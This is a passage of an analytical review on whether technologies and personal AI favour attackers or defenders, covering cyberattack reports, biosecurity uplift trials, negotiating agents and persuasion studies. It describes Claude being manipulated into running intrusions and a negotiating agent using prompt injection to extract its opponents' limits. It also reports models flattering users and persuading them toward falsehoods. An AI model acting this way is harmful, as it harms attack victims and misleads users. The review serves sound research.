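Shapiro and Weidmann (2015), in *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?*, found the opposite in Iraq, where insurgent attacks fell as mobile phone coverage expanded. They combined the locations and start dates of mobile phone towers with military records of 168,730 insurgent attacks from 2004 to 2009. In their strictest test across districts, a typical increase in the number of towers led to about 10% fewer attacks the next month. They also compared towers that brought coverage to a new area with towers that added capacity where phones already worked. Attacks fell by about 40% of the average around the first group, with no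 comparable fall around the second. If phone companies had just been building where they expected peace, attacks should have fallen around both.

The insurgents apparently expected phones to help them. They attacked water and electricity networks but spared the phone network, and even threatened companies that were slow to put up masts. They could use phones to set off bombs and to let lookouts talk to bombers. But phones also let residents report a bomb from home, where neighbours could not see them talking to a soldier. Shapiro and Weidmann think these tips explain most of the decline, although phone tracking may have helped too. They had no direct data on tips or tracking. The effect at district level also faded after about two months, and there were signs that insurgents switched to mortars, which they could fire from further away.

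Shapiro and Siegel's *Coordination and security* uses a mathematical model to show how phones could have both effects. Rebels choose how much violence to commit, and residents then decide whether to inform on them. Residents stay silent until the violence is bad enough to justify the risk of retaliation. Phones lower that risk, so residents will inform at a lower level of violence, and rebels who know this hold back. Violence can fall even if hardly anyone calls, because the rebels fear that more violence would lead people to inform.

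Tips help only if someone can act on them. American and Iraqi forces could raid a house the same night, while many African governments had little ability to do so. Shapiro and Siegel say their model is unsuitable for weak states such as the Democratic Republic of Congo. They also suggest that phones could make violence more likely to break out in a peaceful area but less intense where fighting has already begun. The African study measured whether any violence occurred, and the Iraqi one measured how much.

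Part of the disagreement may come from the data. The African records relied largely on news reports, and journalists are less likely to hear about an attack in a place without phones. Weidmann (2015), in *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data*, tested this in Afghanistan using military records of nearly all insurgent attacks. Attacks in areas with phone coverage were more likely to appear in the international news. When he used only the attacks that made the news, phones seemed to increase violence, but the effect disappeared when he used the full military records. In the African data, the apparent effect was weaker for deadlier attacks, which journalists would probably have heard about anyway. Hollenbach and Pierskalla, in *A Re-Assessment of Reporting Bias*, replied that they found no strong evidence that their result was wholly due to reporting. Phones may therefore have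 increased violence in Africa, but by less than they originally estimated.

The Iraqi result supports one version of the case for personal AI. Shapiro and Weidmann say phones slightly reduced the transaction costs of cooperating with the government. If AI made it similarly easy and safe for a shopkeeper to report an extortion gang, and the police were competent and honest, the gang might demand less. But if the police worked for the gang, the same AI might mostly help the gang organise.

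### Social media in Germany

Facebook contributed to violence against refugees in Germany, even though the country has capable police. The economists Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz studied more than 3,000 attacks on refugees during the refugee crisis that began in 2015. They measured anti-refugee feeling by counting posts about refugees on the Facebook page of Alternative for Germany, a right-wing party. In weeks with more such posts, attacks rose more in towns where people used Facebook heavily than in otherwise similar towns where they used it less.

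Heavy Facebook users might differ from other people in ways that would have led to attacks anyway. Müller and Schwarz therefore looked at internet and Facebook outages, which cut people off for reasons unrelated to refugees. During these outages, the link between the posts and the attacks weakened or disappeared. They claimed only that social media helped extreme views spread and turn into violence, not that it had created the hostility. They also couldn't tell whether any particular attacker had read the posts.

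If Müller and Schwarz are right, social media affected people's willingness to attack rather than their ability, since people didn't need Facebook to learn how to throw a petrol bomb at a building. Amodei's argument about epidemics assumes that the number of people with a motive stays fixed while AI supplies the skill. But AI that people talk to every day could also raise or lower that number.

### The long record of deaths in war

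Studies of single technologies might miss how societies adapt over time. The writer Maxwell Tabarrok argues that the offence-defence balance has rarely changed much, even through technological revolutions. His main evidence is a graph of the share of the world's population killed in war each year from 1400 to 2013. The rate varies a lot from year to year but has almost no long-run trend. It was about as high in 1640, when people fought with swords and horses, as in 1940, when they fought with tanks and aircraft.

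He makes a similar point about newer technologies. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet cyberattacks have not destroyed a large share of the internet's economy. The cost of reading a human genome has fallen about a millionfold without any visible increase in biological attacks. He tentatively suggests that this is because attackers also have to defend themselves. An invader must hold the land it takes, and a hacker must protect his own computers, so a tool that helps attack or defence may help both sides about equally.

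Critics reply that deaths in war don't measure whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. In the First World War, trenches and machine guns gave defenders a great advantage, which led to a long war that killed millions. The number of deaths may depend more on how many losses a country will accept before it gives up. Losses from cyberattacks are a poor measure too, because people would not have put so much of the economy online if they couldn't protect it.

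The death rate also swung widely around the flat trend. The graph uses a logarithmic scale, on which a rise from 1 death per 100,000 people to 10 looks the same as a rise from 10 to 100. With today's population, a rate of 1 would mean about 80,000 deaths a year, and a rate of 100 would mean about eight million. A temporary advantage can also have permanent results, even if the balance of power later recovers. Many states and peoples disappeared because a neighbour was stronger for a few years.

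Tabarrok's evidence still counts against the assumption that better technology must mean more deaths, but it is weaker evidence about small groups. Hanson had asked for data showing that technology was making it easier for small groups to do great damage, but a graph of deaths in war mostly reflects what governments did. Tabarrok's explanation also fails for attackers who expect to die, since they have nothing to defend.

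### Encryption

Encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, gave individuals a strong defence. A few centuries ago, a ruler could hire one expert with a decent chance of breaking a rival's code. In the Second World War, reading the messages from Germany's Enigma machines took large teams of exceptional people. Today anyone can download free software that protects a message better than Enigma did.

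The defender has the advantage because each binary digit added to a key doubles the number of possible keys but adds very little work for the person using it. A key of 128 binary digits has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. A machine that tried a trillion trillion of them every second would need about 11 million years to try them all.

That advantage lasts only if nobody finds a shortcut. A large enough quantum computer would provide one for breaking some common encryption methods, and AI could speed up the mathematical work of finding others. Most attackers instead trick the owner into revealing a password or break into the phone on which the message appears. Strong encryption protects a gang's messages as well as a journalist's. Still, it shows that distributing a powerful tool widely can make people safer from both criminals and governments when the tool can protect its owner but can't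 itself injure anyone.

### How closely AI resembles these technologies

By Cronin's criteria, small open-weight models should spread easily, since they are cheap, simple to use, easy to copy and useful for almost everything. In FFI's *Terrorist Innovation in the Digital Age*, she writes that potentially lethal digital technologies have more in common with dynamite than with nuclear weapons. Models can also spread faster than dynamite did, because the bombers in her data seem to have depended on a factory within about 150 miles, while a person can download a model from another continent in an afternoon.

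The largest difference between AI and dynamite is that AI can help both attackers and defenders design new tools. Revolutionaries had to work out how to use dynamite by trial and error, and the police could study each new device they found.

The statistical studies are harder to apply to AI because it changes so much in a year. Donohue and his colleagues could follow the effect of a law for ten years because handguns changed little in that time. A study of what one generation of AI models did to crime may be out of date by the time it is published. The finding from Iraq and Africa, that the effect depends on whether somebody capable can respond, is the most likely to carry over because it is about institutions rather than a particular device.

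Jennifer Spindel, another of the reviewers in the roundtable, observes that Nobel did not collect information on the groups that used dynamite in attacks, whereas drones made by the Chinese company DJI sent their location back to the manufacturer at every launch. AI companies can similarly monitor the use of models they host, but not of open-weight models that people run themselves.

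## What has been seen since capable AI spread

Official warnings and several Anthropic reports on customers who misused its hosted models suggest that AI-assisted attacks on computers rose sharply in autumn 2026. There is much less evidence about violence and everyday disputes.

### One person doing a team's work

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a group working for the Chinese state. The group manipulated Anthropic's model, Claude, into trying to break into about 30 organisations worldwide, according to Fortune (2025). Claude carried out attacks itself instead of only giving advice.

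Others soon used the same method. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, found it among every class of attacker the company investigated, from intelligence services to lone individuals. In spring 2026, one French-speaking activist used Claude against European political parties, media and think tanks, broke into at least 14 of 42 targets, and took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The activist also built a search engine, filled it with tens of millions of stolen records, and put it online so that others could look up people linked to a political movement by name.

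The activist may have seen this as a way to hold a powerful movement to account. If so, it was a form of mutual checking, but it also exposed ordinary members and donors.

A group that included two Chinese undergraduates targeted about fifty organisations and copied citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia. A criminal who had AI agents do nearly all the work broke into a software supplier and used that access to take data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

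Anthropic's evidence on hacking partly supports Amodei's fear that AI will give skill to people who have only the motive. In a study of 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic found that technical skill no longer separated high-risk attackers from low-risk ones. High-risk attackers stood out instead by how well they organised the AI's work. But the undergraduates were studying computing, and one had been an intern at a security company, so their case shows AI multiplying the output of people who already had some skill rather than giving skill to a disturbed loner.

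An attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina is closer to what Amodei fears. The attacker chose the target and asked an AI agent to find a way in, with almost no guidance, and the agent succeeded within 90 minutes. An analyst at the security company CrowdStrike described the case in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026), and added that many attackers use older open models whose safeguards are easy to overcome.

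Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable, and says they aren't typical of misuse. Its investigators judged that such campaigns would have needed many skilled people a year earlier, but they didn't base this on a controlled trial. Its reports cover misuse of its own models, not open-weight ones.

Even monitoring of hosted models can identify the wrong person. The activist worked for a month with stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a hosted model. The keys' owners paid for the computing, and the attacks appeared to come from them.

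Anthropic also found nine covert attempts to influence public opinion, most of which reached few people. A French advertising agency used Claude to help fill about 70 fake news websites with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but most of the articles Anthropic identified drew little visible response. A Russian operation in the Central African Republic reached a real audience because it could broadcast its material on an established radio station. AI made propaganda easy to write, but the operators still needed a way to get people's attention.

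### The rise in autumn 2026

Japan has the most detailed public figures. Companies there must report certain leaks of personal data to the Personal Information Protection Commission, a government regulator. The table shows how many reports of unauthorised access the commission received in 2026. The counts come from its *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), and the daily average is calculated from them.

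| Period | Reports | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 |

The daily rate in October was about five times September's and more than nine times April's. The commission received 2,094 reports in these six and a half months, compared with 1,256 in the whole previous fiscal year. The counts of people affected by the leaks add up to about 260 million, roughly twice Japan's population, but Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) notes that this total includes many people more than once.

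The number of attacks probably rose less steeply than the number of reports. When a company hands its customers' data to a contractor and someone breaks into the contractor, both may report the same event. On 13 November, for example, an attack on one Japanese data service led to breaches affecting about 2,200 companies, according to *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). If each of those companies had filed a report, that one attack would have produced more reports than the commission received from April to mid-October. But the figures also miss some attacks, because they leave out most financial and telecommunications firms.

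A private research firm counted 237 data breaches in Japan in November. The regulator counted 830 in half of October, but the two collect their figures differently, so we can't tell from these counts whether attacks had slowed. Of the firm's 237 cases, 52 came through suppliers of business software, up from fewer than ten a month until the summer.

It is also unclear how much of the rise AI caused. *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that many of the breaches are "thought" to have involved AI, but the regulator's table sorts them by size, not by the tools attackers used. The main reason to suspect AI is that other countries reported more AI-assisted attacks at about the same time.

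Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) reported on 22 September that software makers were releasing fixes at record rates but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November the head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber agency, warned of an "unprecedented rise" in cyberattacks in the coming months. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reported that experts had still not seen attackers exploit more flaws.

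Three weeks later, in the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), three of its officials reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Perhaps reports from victims took weeks to arrive. Attackers may also have begun using AI for attacks they would have carried out anyway, so AI-assisted attacks could rise without much change in the total. News coverage of the warning gives no count that would settle the matter.

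The American warnings also contain few numbers. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government and Private Sector* (2026), published on 5 December, dates the AI-enabled campaigns to "at least October". (An executive order tells American agencies to call AI "super intelligence".) According to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026), the FBI announced no arrests and didn't identify the attackers. Another American agency said only that it had responded to "numerous" attacks.

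Investigators may also miss the more careful attackers. The NCSC says in Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) that current AI tools are easy to detect because they make so many attempts so quickly, but it warns that future tools might be stealthier. An attacker who used AI only to plan might leave no sign of it. But investigators who are looking for AI may credit it with attacks that an older automated tool could have carried out.

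Still, the warnings from Britain and the United States, the surge in Japan and Anthropic's cases are hard to explain if AI has made no difference to attackers. They also weaken the idea that fear of being caught will restrain people with AI. Analysts told Johnson that hackers increasingly build new software for each attack, which makes it harder to recognise a group by its tools.

### New defences

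Defenders have also used AI on a large scale. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, so that they could secure their software first. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a June review of the public evidence, Epoch AI found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. It was less clear that the model was much better in practice at finding flaws, the skill defenders need most.

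On 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The selected organisations therefore had the new abilities about two months before the public got a restricted version.

Software makers have been repairing more flaws. The head of the NCSC said in November that large technology companies were fixing hundreds in a single update, and that the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many of the world's servers, had received more than a thousand repairs in a month. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, equal effort by both sides starts to favour the defender once each has found half the flaws. Nobody knows how many flaws remain in Linux, so a thousand repairs could mean that it is nearing that point or that it has many more flaws than anyone thought.

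A mathematical proof can rule out a whole class of software flaws without anyone having to find each one. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written computer-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which are pieces of code that other programs reuse. Such work used to be very slow. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. The new proofs are progress towards the verifiably secure code on which Zuckerberg's long-term confidence rests.

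But each proof covers only the properties that someone chose to prove. One proof shows that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It doesn't stop an attacker who has stolen an employee's password. In its September report, Anthropic lists stolen passwords and similar credentials among the familiar weaknesses behind the attacks it describes. The AI models that broke into real companies' systems during tests in the summer of 2026 also mostly got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials.

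The NCSC finds it encouraging that none of the weaknesses in the attacks it saw were new, and that good security practice could have prevented "nearly everything". But this also means that many organisations had time to fix these weaknesses and did not.

### Who the defences reach

Before a repair protects an organisation, someone has to notice that the faulty program is in use there, test the new version, install it and deal with whatever stops working. A bank may have a department for this. At the rural clinic, the job may fall to a receptionist or to an outside technician who comes once a month, whereas the agent in Argentina needed only 90 minutes.

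Installing repairs quickly can also do damage. Johnson reports that technology outages in the United States in autumn 2026 appeared to result partly from organisations rushing to fix flaws that AI had found. A clinic that can't manage a day without its appointment system has a reason to delay repairs, even though this leaves it exposed.

Personal AI could do some of this work, but defenders can't yet use it as freely as attackers can, according to Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official. He expects AI to help attackers more in the short term, because systems that defend a network by themselves aren't reliable enough. Much of the difference probably arises because defenders have more to lose from a mistake. An attacker whose agent crashes a stranger's server can move on to the next one, but if the clinic's own agent changes the wrong setting, doctors may lose access to their patients' records.

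Smaller organisations also depend on suppliers whose systems they can't repair. The 2,200 Japanese companies could have installed every update on their own computers and still lost data in the November attack. Their customers had even less control. A personal AI might warn someone that a shop has leaked her address and help her spot the fraudulent messages that follow, but it can't fix the shop's database or get the address back. Zuckerberg's picture of everyone repairing their own systems leaves out the many systems that hold people's data but belong to someone else.

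Public records probably make defence look weaker than it is, because official counts of breaches leave out the attacks that defence prevents. If the clinic's AI closes a security gap on Monday and an attacker tries it on Tuesday, the attack fails and nobody files a report. Other criminals may never try because they expect to fail.

A few months of figures also cannot show whether the rise will last. Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, and others compare the coming years to a forest fire, which does great damage but also clears the dry brush that would feed the next one. On this view, attacks should fall once organisations have fixed or replaced their neglected systems. That is plausible for attacks on old flaws, which are limited in number, but less certain when attackers adapt. A Russian espionage group in Anthropic's report used AI agents that detected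 when security software recognised the group's tools and rebuilt them until it no longer did. If many groups can do that, defenders will have to keep replacing their methods too.

### Violent attacks

Police have found chatbot conversations in several investigations of violence. On 1 January 2025, an American soldier shot himself in a vehicle that exploded outside a Las Vegas hotel, injuring seven people. Police said he had used ChatGPT while planning the attack. OpenAI replied that its model had given him information already available on the internet and had warned him against harmful activity. He was serving in the army's special forces, so he probably needed less help than most people would.

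In May 2025, a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The explosion killed him and injured four others. According to court documents, he had asked an AI chat program about explosives, and a second man had allegedly sent him large quantities of chemicals. The chatbot may have saved the bomber some time, but the documents don't show that he would have failed without it. He needed materials to carry out the attack, which supports Amodei's and Zuckerberg's case for controlling dangerous supplies.

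A third case shows a limit of monitoring. In February 2026, an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account in June 2025 over violent content. It had considered telling the police but decided that the conversations didn't show a credible and imminent plan. The attacker used guns, so the chatbot's possible influence on motive matters more than any skill it might have supplied. That influence is very hard to establish.

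Such cases will become more common even if AI has no effect on violence. If half the adults in a country use chatbots, about half of its violent attackers will probably have used one too, just as most of them will have used a search engine. To show that AI increased violence, researchers would need to find more attacks than there would otherwise have been, or attacks that the attackers couldn't have carried out without AI, and these three cases show neither.

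The evidence so far doesn't show that the danger is small, either. Nobody knows how many people gave up after a model refused to help, or how many felt calmer after talking to one. Anthropic lists biological misuse and weapons development among the activity it disrupted, but when a company bans an account early, no one can tell what its owner would have done. No one has carried out a mass attack with an AI-designed disease, but that is only mildly reassuring, because it isn't clear that many people have been able to.

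### Lawsuits and complaints

AI has already helped some people defend themselves in ordinary disputes. In October 2025, NBC News reported on Lynn White, a tenant in Long Beach, California, who was behind on her rent and had lost her eviction case. She used ChatGPT and the AI search service Perplexity to prepare an appeal without a lawyer, and won. Zuckerberg hopes for results like this, since the landlord's greater means no longer decided the case.

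Others have wasted courts' time by submitting material that AI invented, usually references to cases that don't exist. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which judges dealt with such material. It had more than 500 entries by November 2025, some involving lawyers and some involving people representing themselves. The other side and the judge lose time on each invented case because somebody has to search for it to be sure it doesn't exist.

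The database can't show how common AI-written filings are or whether they increase the number of lawsuits. Judges notice citations to invented cases, but a competent filing written with AI looks like any other. If a tenant uses AI to write a letter that persuades the landlord to return a deposit, the dispute never reaches court.

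## What experiments with people and AI agents show

The attacks and lawsuits of 2025 and 2026 don't show what the same people would have done without AI. A randomised trial can come closer to showing this. Researchers decide by chance who gets AI and who doesn't, so a large difference between the two groups probably comes from the AI. Researchers have also had AI agents bargain with one another and play the leaders of rival countries.

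### Novices in the laboratory

Amodei fears that AI will supply the skill that people with a motive for mass killing usually lack. Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran the largest public laboratory test of this, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The participants were 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. They spent eight weeks on tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone could search the internet, and 77 participants, chosen at random, could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off.

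Four of the 77 people with AI finished the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference that small could easily be chance. AI did seem to help people along the way, since the AI group did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6 times. Amodei reported a doubling or tripling from Anthropic's own tests. The range includes a doubling but not a tripling, although the two organisations measured different things.

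The trial could also have missed a real effect, because so few people finished the core tasks. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing them, a trial with these numbers would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The participants had an easier job than an attacker in some ways, since they worked in a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials. But they also had to stop after eight weeks and couldn't ask another person for help, which made their job harder.

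Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, perhaps because some manual skills are easier to learn by watching. People with AI lost confidence in it over the weeks, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Many of those with AI also used it poorly, and two in five never uploaded a photograph of their work, although the models could have checked it for mistakes.

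Bad advice held the participants back, as did their lack of hands-on skill. Researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND reviewed the participants' conversations with the models. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), they report that the models often gave wrong answers, even on work that needed only a computer, and that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. A repeat of the trial with newer models might therefore find a larger effect. The trial had started nearly eight months before Hong and colleagues published it, so most of the models were at least that old by then.

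### Novices at a desk

AI helped novices far more when the work needed no laboratory. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 people difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with or without AI. Those with AI were about four times as accurate. They also beat experts working without AI on three of the four tests that had expert scores. Most participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

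The models often scored higher alone than with a novice in charge. This suggests that users' incompetence may offer less protection as agents do more of the work themselves, because users will have fewer chances to spoil it.

There are reasons for some caution about the fourfold figure. The researchers randomly assigned only some participants to work with or without AI, and the others alternated between the two. Most of those doing written tasks earned an hourly rate, with no bonus for correct answers. That discouraged cheating, but it also gave people without AI little reason to persist with a hard problem. The newest model in the study was about nine months old at publication.

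An older trial, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, from January 2024, found a much smaller effect. In it, 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students worked on questions about biological threats. Those with GPT-4, then ten months old, scored slightly higher on average than those with only the internet, but the difference was not statistically significant. The larger effect in the newer study is consistent with the models' rapid improvement, though the two studies set different tasks.

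The UK AI Security Institute is more worried than Active Site's result alone would suggest. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the institute found that non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as those using only the internet. Its internal studies also found that novices with AI could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. Outsiders can't assess these internal studies as well as they can Active Site's study, which described its methods in detail and registered its main test in advance.

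People with basic university training in biology may be more of a concern than novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of this research, suggests that they may gain more from AI because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. There are far fewer of them than novices, but they start much closer to having the skill. Active Site's trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks of experience in the relevant techniques, so it can't show how much AI would have helped them.

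The choice of baseline also matters. Before releasing its model Beam, the developer Reflection ran a small trial that compared it with Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model, rather than with the internet. That comparison helps show whether one more release adds to the danger. But if every developer compares its model with the previous one, each release may look harmless while the total danger keeps growing. Reflection says in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that the trial's results were not statistically significant and that it involved no laboratory work.

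Together, these studies suggest that mid-2025 AI gave novices a lot of knowledge but only a little practical ability. Joy's worry about weapons that require only knowledge therefore did not yet apply to viruses. The models have improved a great deal since then.

### Agents that bargain

Krier's proposal for settling disputes through AI agents requires agents that can reach a deal without giving away their owners' interests. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, held a competition to find out what makes such an agent effective. 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for a negotiating agent. Each agent bargained with every other over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease and a job offer, in about 120,000 negotiations. All the agents ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, so they differed only in their instructions.

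Agents instructed to be friendly reached more deals, while domineering agents gained more from the deals they reached. In the lease and job negotiations, where the two sides could trade concessions on different issues, the friendly agents earned more overall because they failed to reach a deal less often. So even an agent that pursues only its owner's gain has a reason to be friendly, at least when both sides can benefit.

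*Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) suggests that the best mix of warmth and dominance probably depends on who has more power. It cites earlier research on people in which anger won concessions only from opponents with poor alternatives. A tenant with nowhere else to live may be in that position.

The agent that took the largest share for itself used prompt injection to make its opponents reveal what they were willing to accept. Prompt injection means hiding commands in a message so that the other side's AI obeys them. In the earlier dispute over the drums, Ben valued quiet at $50 and paid Ana $40 for it. If Ana's agent could make Ben's agent reveal the $50, it could demand $49. The drumming would still stop, but Ben would be only $1 better off and Ana would take nearly all of the benefit.

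The trickster didn't win the competition, because the scoring also counted how the other side felt about the negotiation, and it ranked in the bottom 4% on that measure. The winner planned carefully before each negotiation and guarded its plan against prompt injection. It reached a deal 81% of the time, and its opponents were among the most satisfied. The result is encouraging, but it depends partly on a scoring rule that rewards goodwill, and no such rule applies to a fraudster who never expects to meet the victim again.

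### Stronger and weaker agents

Zuckerberg's example of the superintelligent lawyer assumes that everyone has one. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) simulated what happens when one side's agent is better. They had nine models haggle over real products, including cars, electronics and houses, at realistic prices. When a strong buyer's agent faced a weak seller's agent, the seller got 7% to 14% less than when both sides had the strong model. When the buyer had the weak agent, the buyer paid 1% to 2% more, which is $200 to $400 on a $20,000 car.

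Larger versions of the same model also got better deals than smaller ones. Zhu and colleagues point out that this could hurt consumers who run a small model on their own device and bargain with a merchant's large one. A person who chooses an open-weight model to be independent of the big companies may therefore get worse deals.

Weak agents also followed instructions less reliably. The weakest buyer's agent exceeded its owner's budget in about 12% of cases, compared with 3% or less for the better ones. Some agents told the seller their budget and then paid more than the list price. Current models probably make fewer such mistakes, since the weak agents ran on models such as GPT-3.5, which was already outdated in 2025.

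Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 experiment in which AI agents traded real belongings for 69 of the company's employees. Each employee told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, then left an agent to trade for them with $100. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The employees rated the deals as fair on average and then exchanged the goods, although one man's agent had bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Nearly half of the employees said they would pay for such a service.

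Anthropic also ran parallel versions of the market, randomly giving each person's agent either a strong model, Claude Opus 4.5, or a weaker one, Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, the strong model got about $2.70 more when selling and paid about $2.45 less when buying, roughly an eighth of the $20 average price. A broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 with the strong model and $38 with the weak one. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference.

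People with the weaker model did not notice that they had done worse, and they rated their deals as just as fair. Of the 28 people who had the stronger model in one mixed market and the weaker model in another, 11 preferred their results with the weaker one. This is a problem for Krier's expectation that users will abandon agents that don't serve them well. The tenant whose agent settles for half the deposit may be grateful to it. She also has no quarrel with the landlord, so her case would look peaceful if peace were measured by the number of disputes.

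Anthropic has a financial interest in this result because it sells both models and gains if customers choose the more expensive one. But Zhu and colleagues found a similar advantage for stronger models from other companies.

For *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), Microsoft researchers built a simulated market in which customers' AI agents looked for restaurants and contractors and dealt with the businesses' agents. The best models came close to the best possible results for customers, but only when the search tool showed them the right businesses. Results got much worse as the market grew. All the models also strongly favoured the first offer they received, so a business gained 10 to 30 times as much from replying fast as from making a better offer.

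An owner could correct this bias by telling the agent to wait for several offers. If the owner doesn't know about the bias, the advantage goes to whoever can pay for the fastest replies. The congestion that Shahidi and colleagues warned about could make the bias worse, because an agent with thousands of messages to read has more reason to stop at the first acceptable offer.

None of these experiments tested whether agents prevent fights. An agent that disliked an offer could walk away, but it couldn't threaten anyone, seize the goods or break a promise later, which are the options that can lead to war in Fearon's model. The experiments show that agents can make bargaining easy, and that the stronger agent takes more of the gain.

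### Mediation and persuasion

Some disputes are about beliefs, and people can't settle those with a payment. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether AI could help people find common ground on political questions such as immigration and the voting age. They called their system the "Habermas Machine" after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought people could reach agreement through fair and reasoned discussion.

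Each member of a small group writes down an opinion. An AI system drafts several statements for the whole group and predicts how each member would rank them. It then shows the group the statement with the broadest predicted support, collects criticisms and writes a new version. More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiments. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of a human mediator 56% of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points on average.

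The human mediators were ordinary participants, so the comparison doesn't show that AI mediates better than a professional. The participants also didn't risk losing a home or a job if their group agreed on the wrong thing. Still, the system helped people who disagreed endorse the same statement, and it could do so for thousands of groups at once.

Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand also published an encouraging result in 2024. They asked 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory to explain their reasons to GPT-4 Turbo, which replied with counterarguments and evidence. Three rounds of conversation reduced belief in the theory by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. Belief hardly changed in the comparison group, who talked to the AI about something unrelated. Many people had assumed that evidence could not change the minds of conspiracy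 believers.

But the researchers had told the AI to argue for the truth. In a study released in January 2026, Costello and colleagues had GPT-4o argue either for or against a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about. The AI raised belief about as effectively as it lowered it, and the standard model promoted the theory nearly as readily as a version without safeguards. Participants rated the AI more favourably when it argued for the theory than when it argued against it. Telling the model to use only accurate information greatly reduced its power to mislead, but a propagandist would have no reason to give that instruction.

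Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues studied political persuasion on a much larger scale in 2025. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain each talked to one of 19 models about political issues. Extra training for persuasion made a model up to 51% more persuasive, and different instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. With this training, a small open-weight model was about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one. A political movement could therefore run its own persuader on modest hardware without any company's permission.

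Conversations in experiments differ from political campaigns because researchers pay people to listen. Most of the covert influence operations Anthropic found had trouble getting anyone's attention. A personal AI already has its owner's attention, so whoever controls its instructions could have much more influence than someone running a fake news website. This makes Goertzel's question about who controls the agents more important.

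### Flattery in personal quarrels

Personal AI may also affect quarrels by agreeing with its user, even if nobody intends that effect. Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in 2025 that eleven leading models gave approving responses to users' actions about 50% more often than people did, including when users described deceiving or manipulating someone.

The researchers then ran experiments with 1,604 people. In one experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering chatbot or a more critical one. Those who talked to the flattering chatbot became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted their chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

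If Ana and Ben had each consulted such a chatbot about the drums, both might have become less willing to compromise. Flattery could also push their forecasts too far apart for a settlement, even if they used the same AI. The experiment measured only what people said they would do shortly after one conversation, not whether their quarrels later got worse.

Cheng and colleagues found that customers like being told they are right. The customer demand that Zuckerberg counts on to keep companies honest might therefore also reward agents that flatter their users and make quarrels harder to settle, unless people learn to value a critical adviser. A mediator chosen by both sides has less reason to flatter either.

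### Simulated crises

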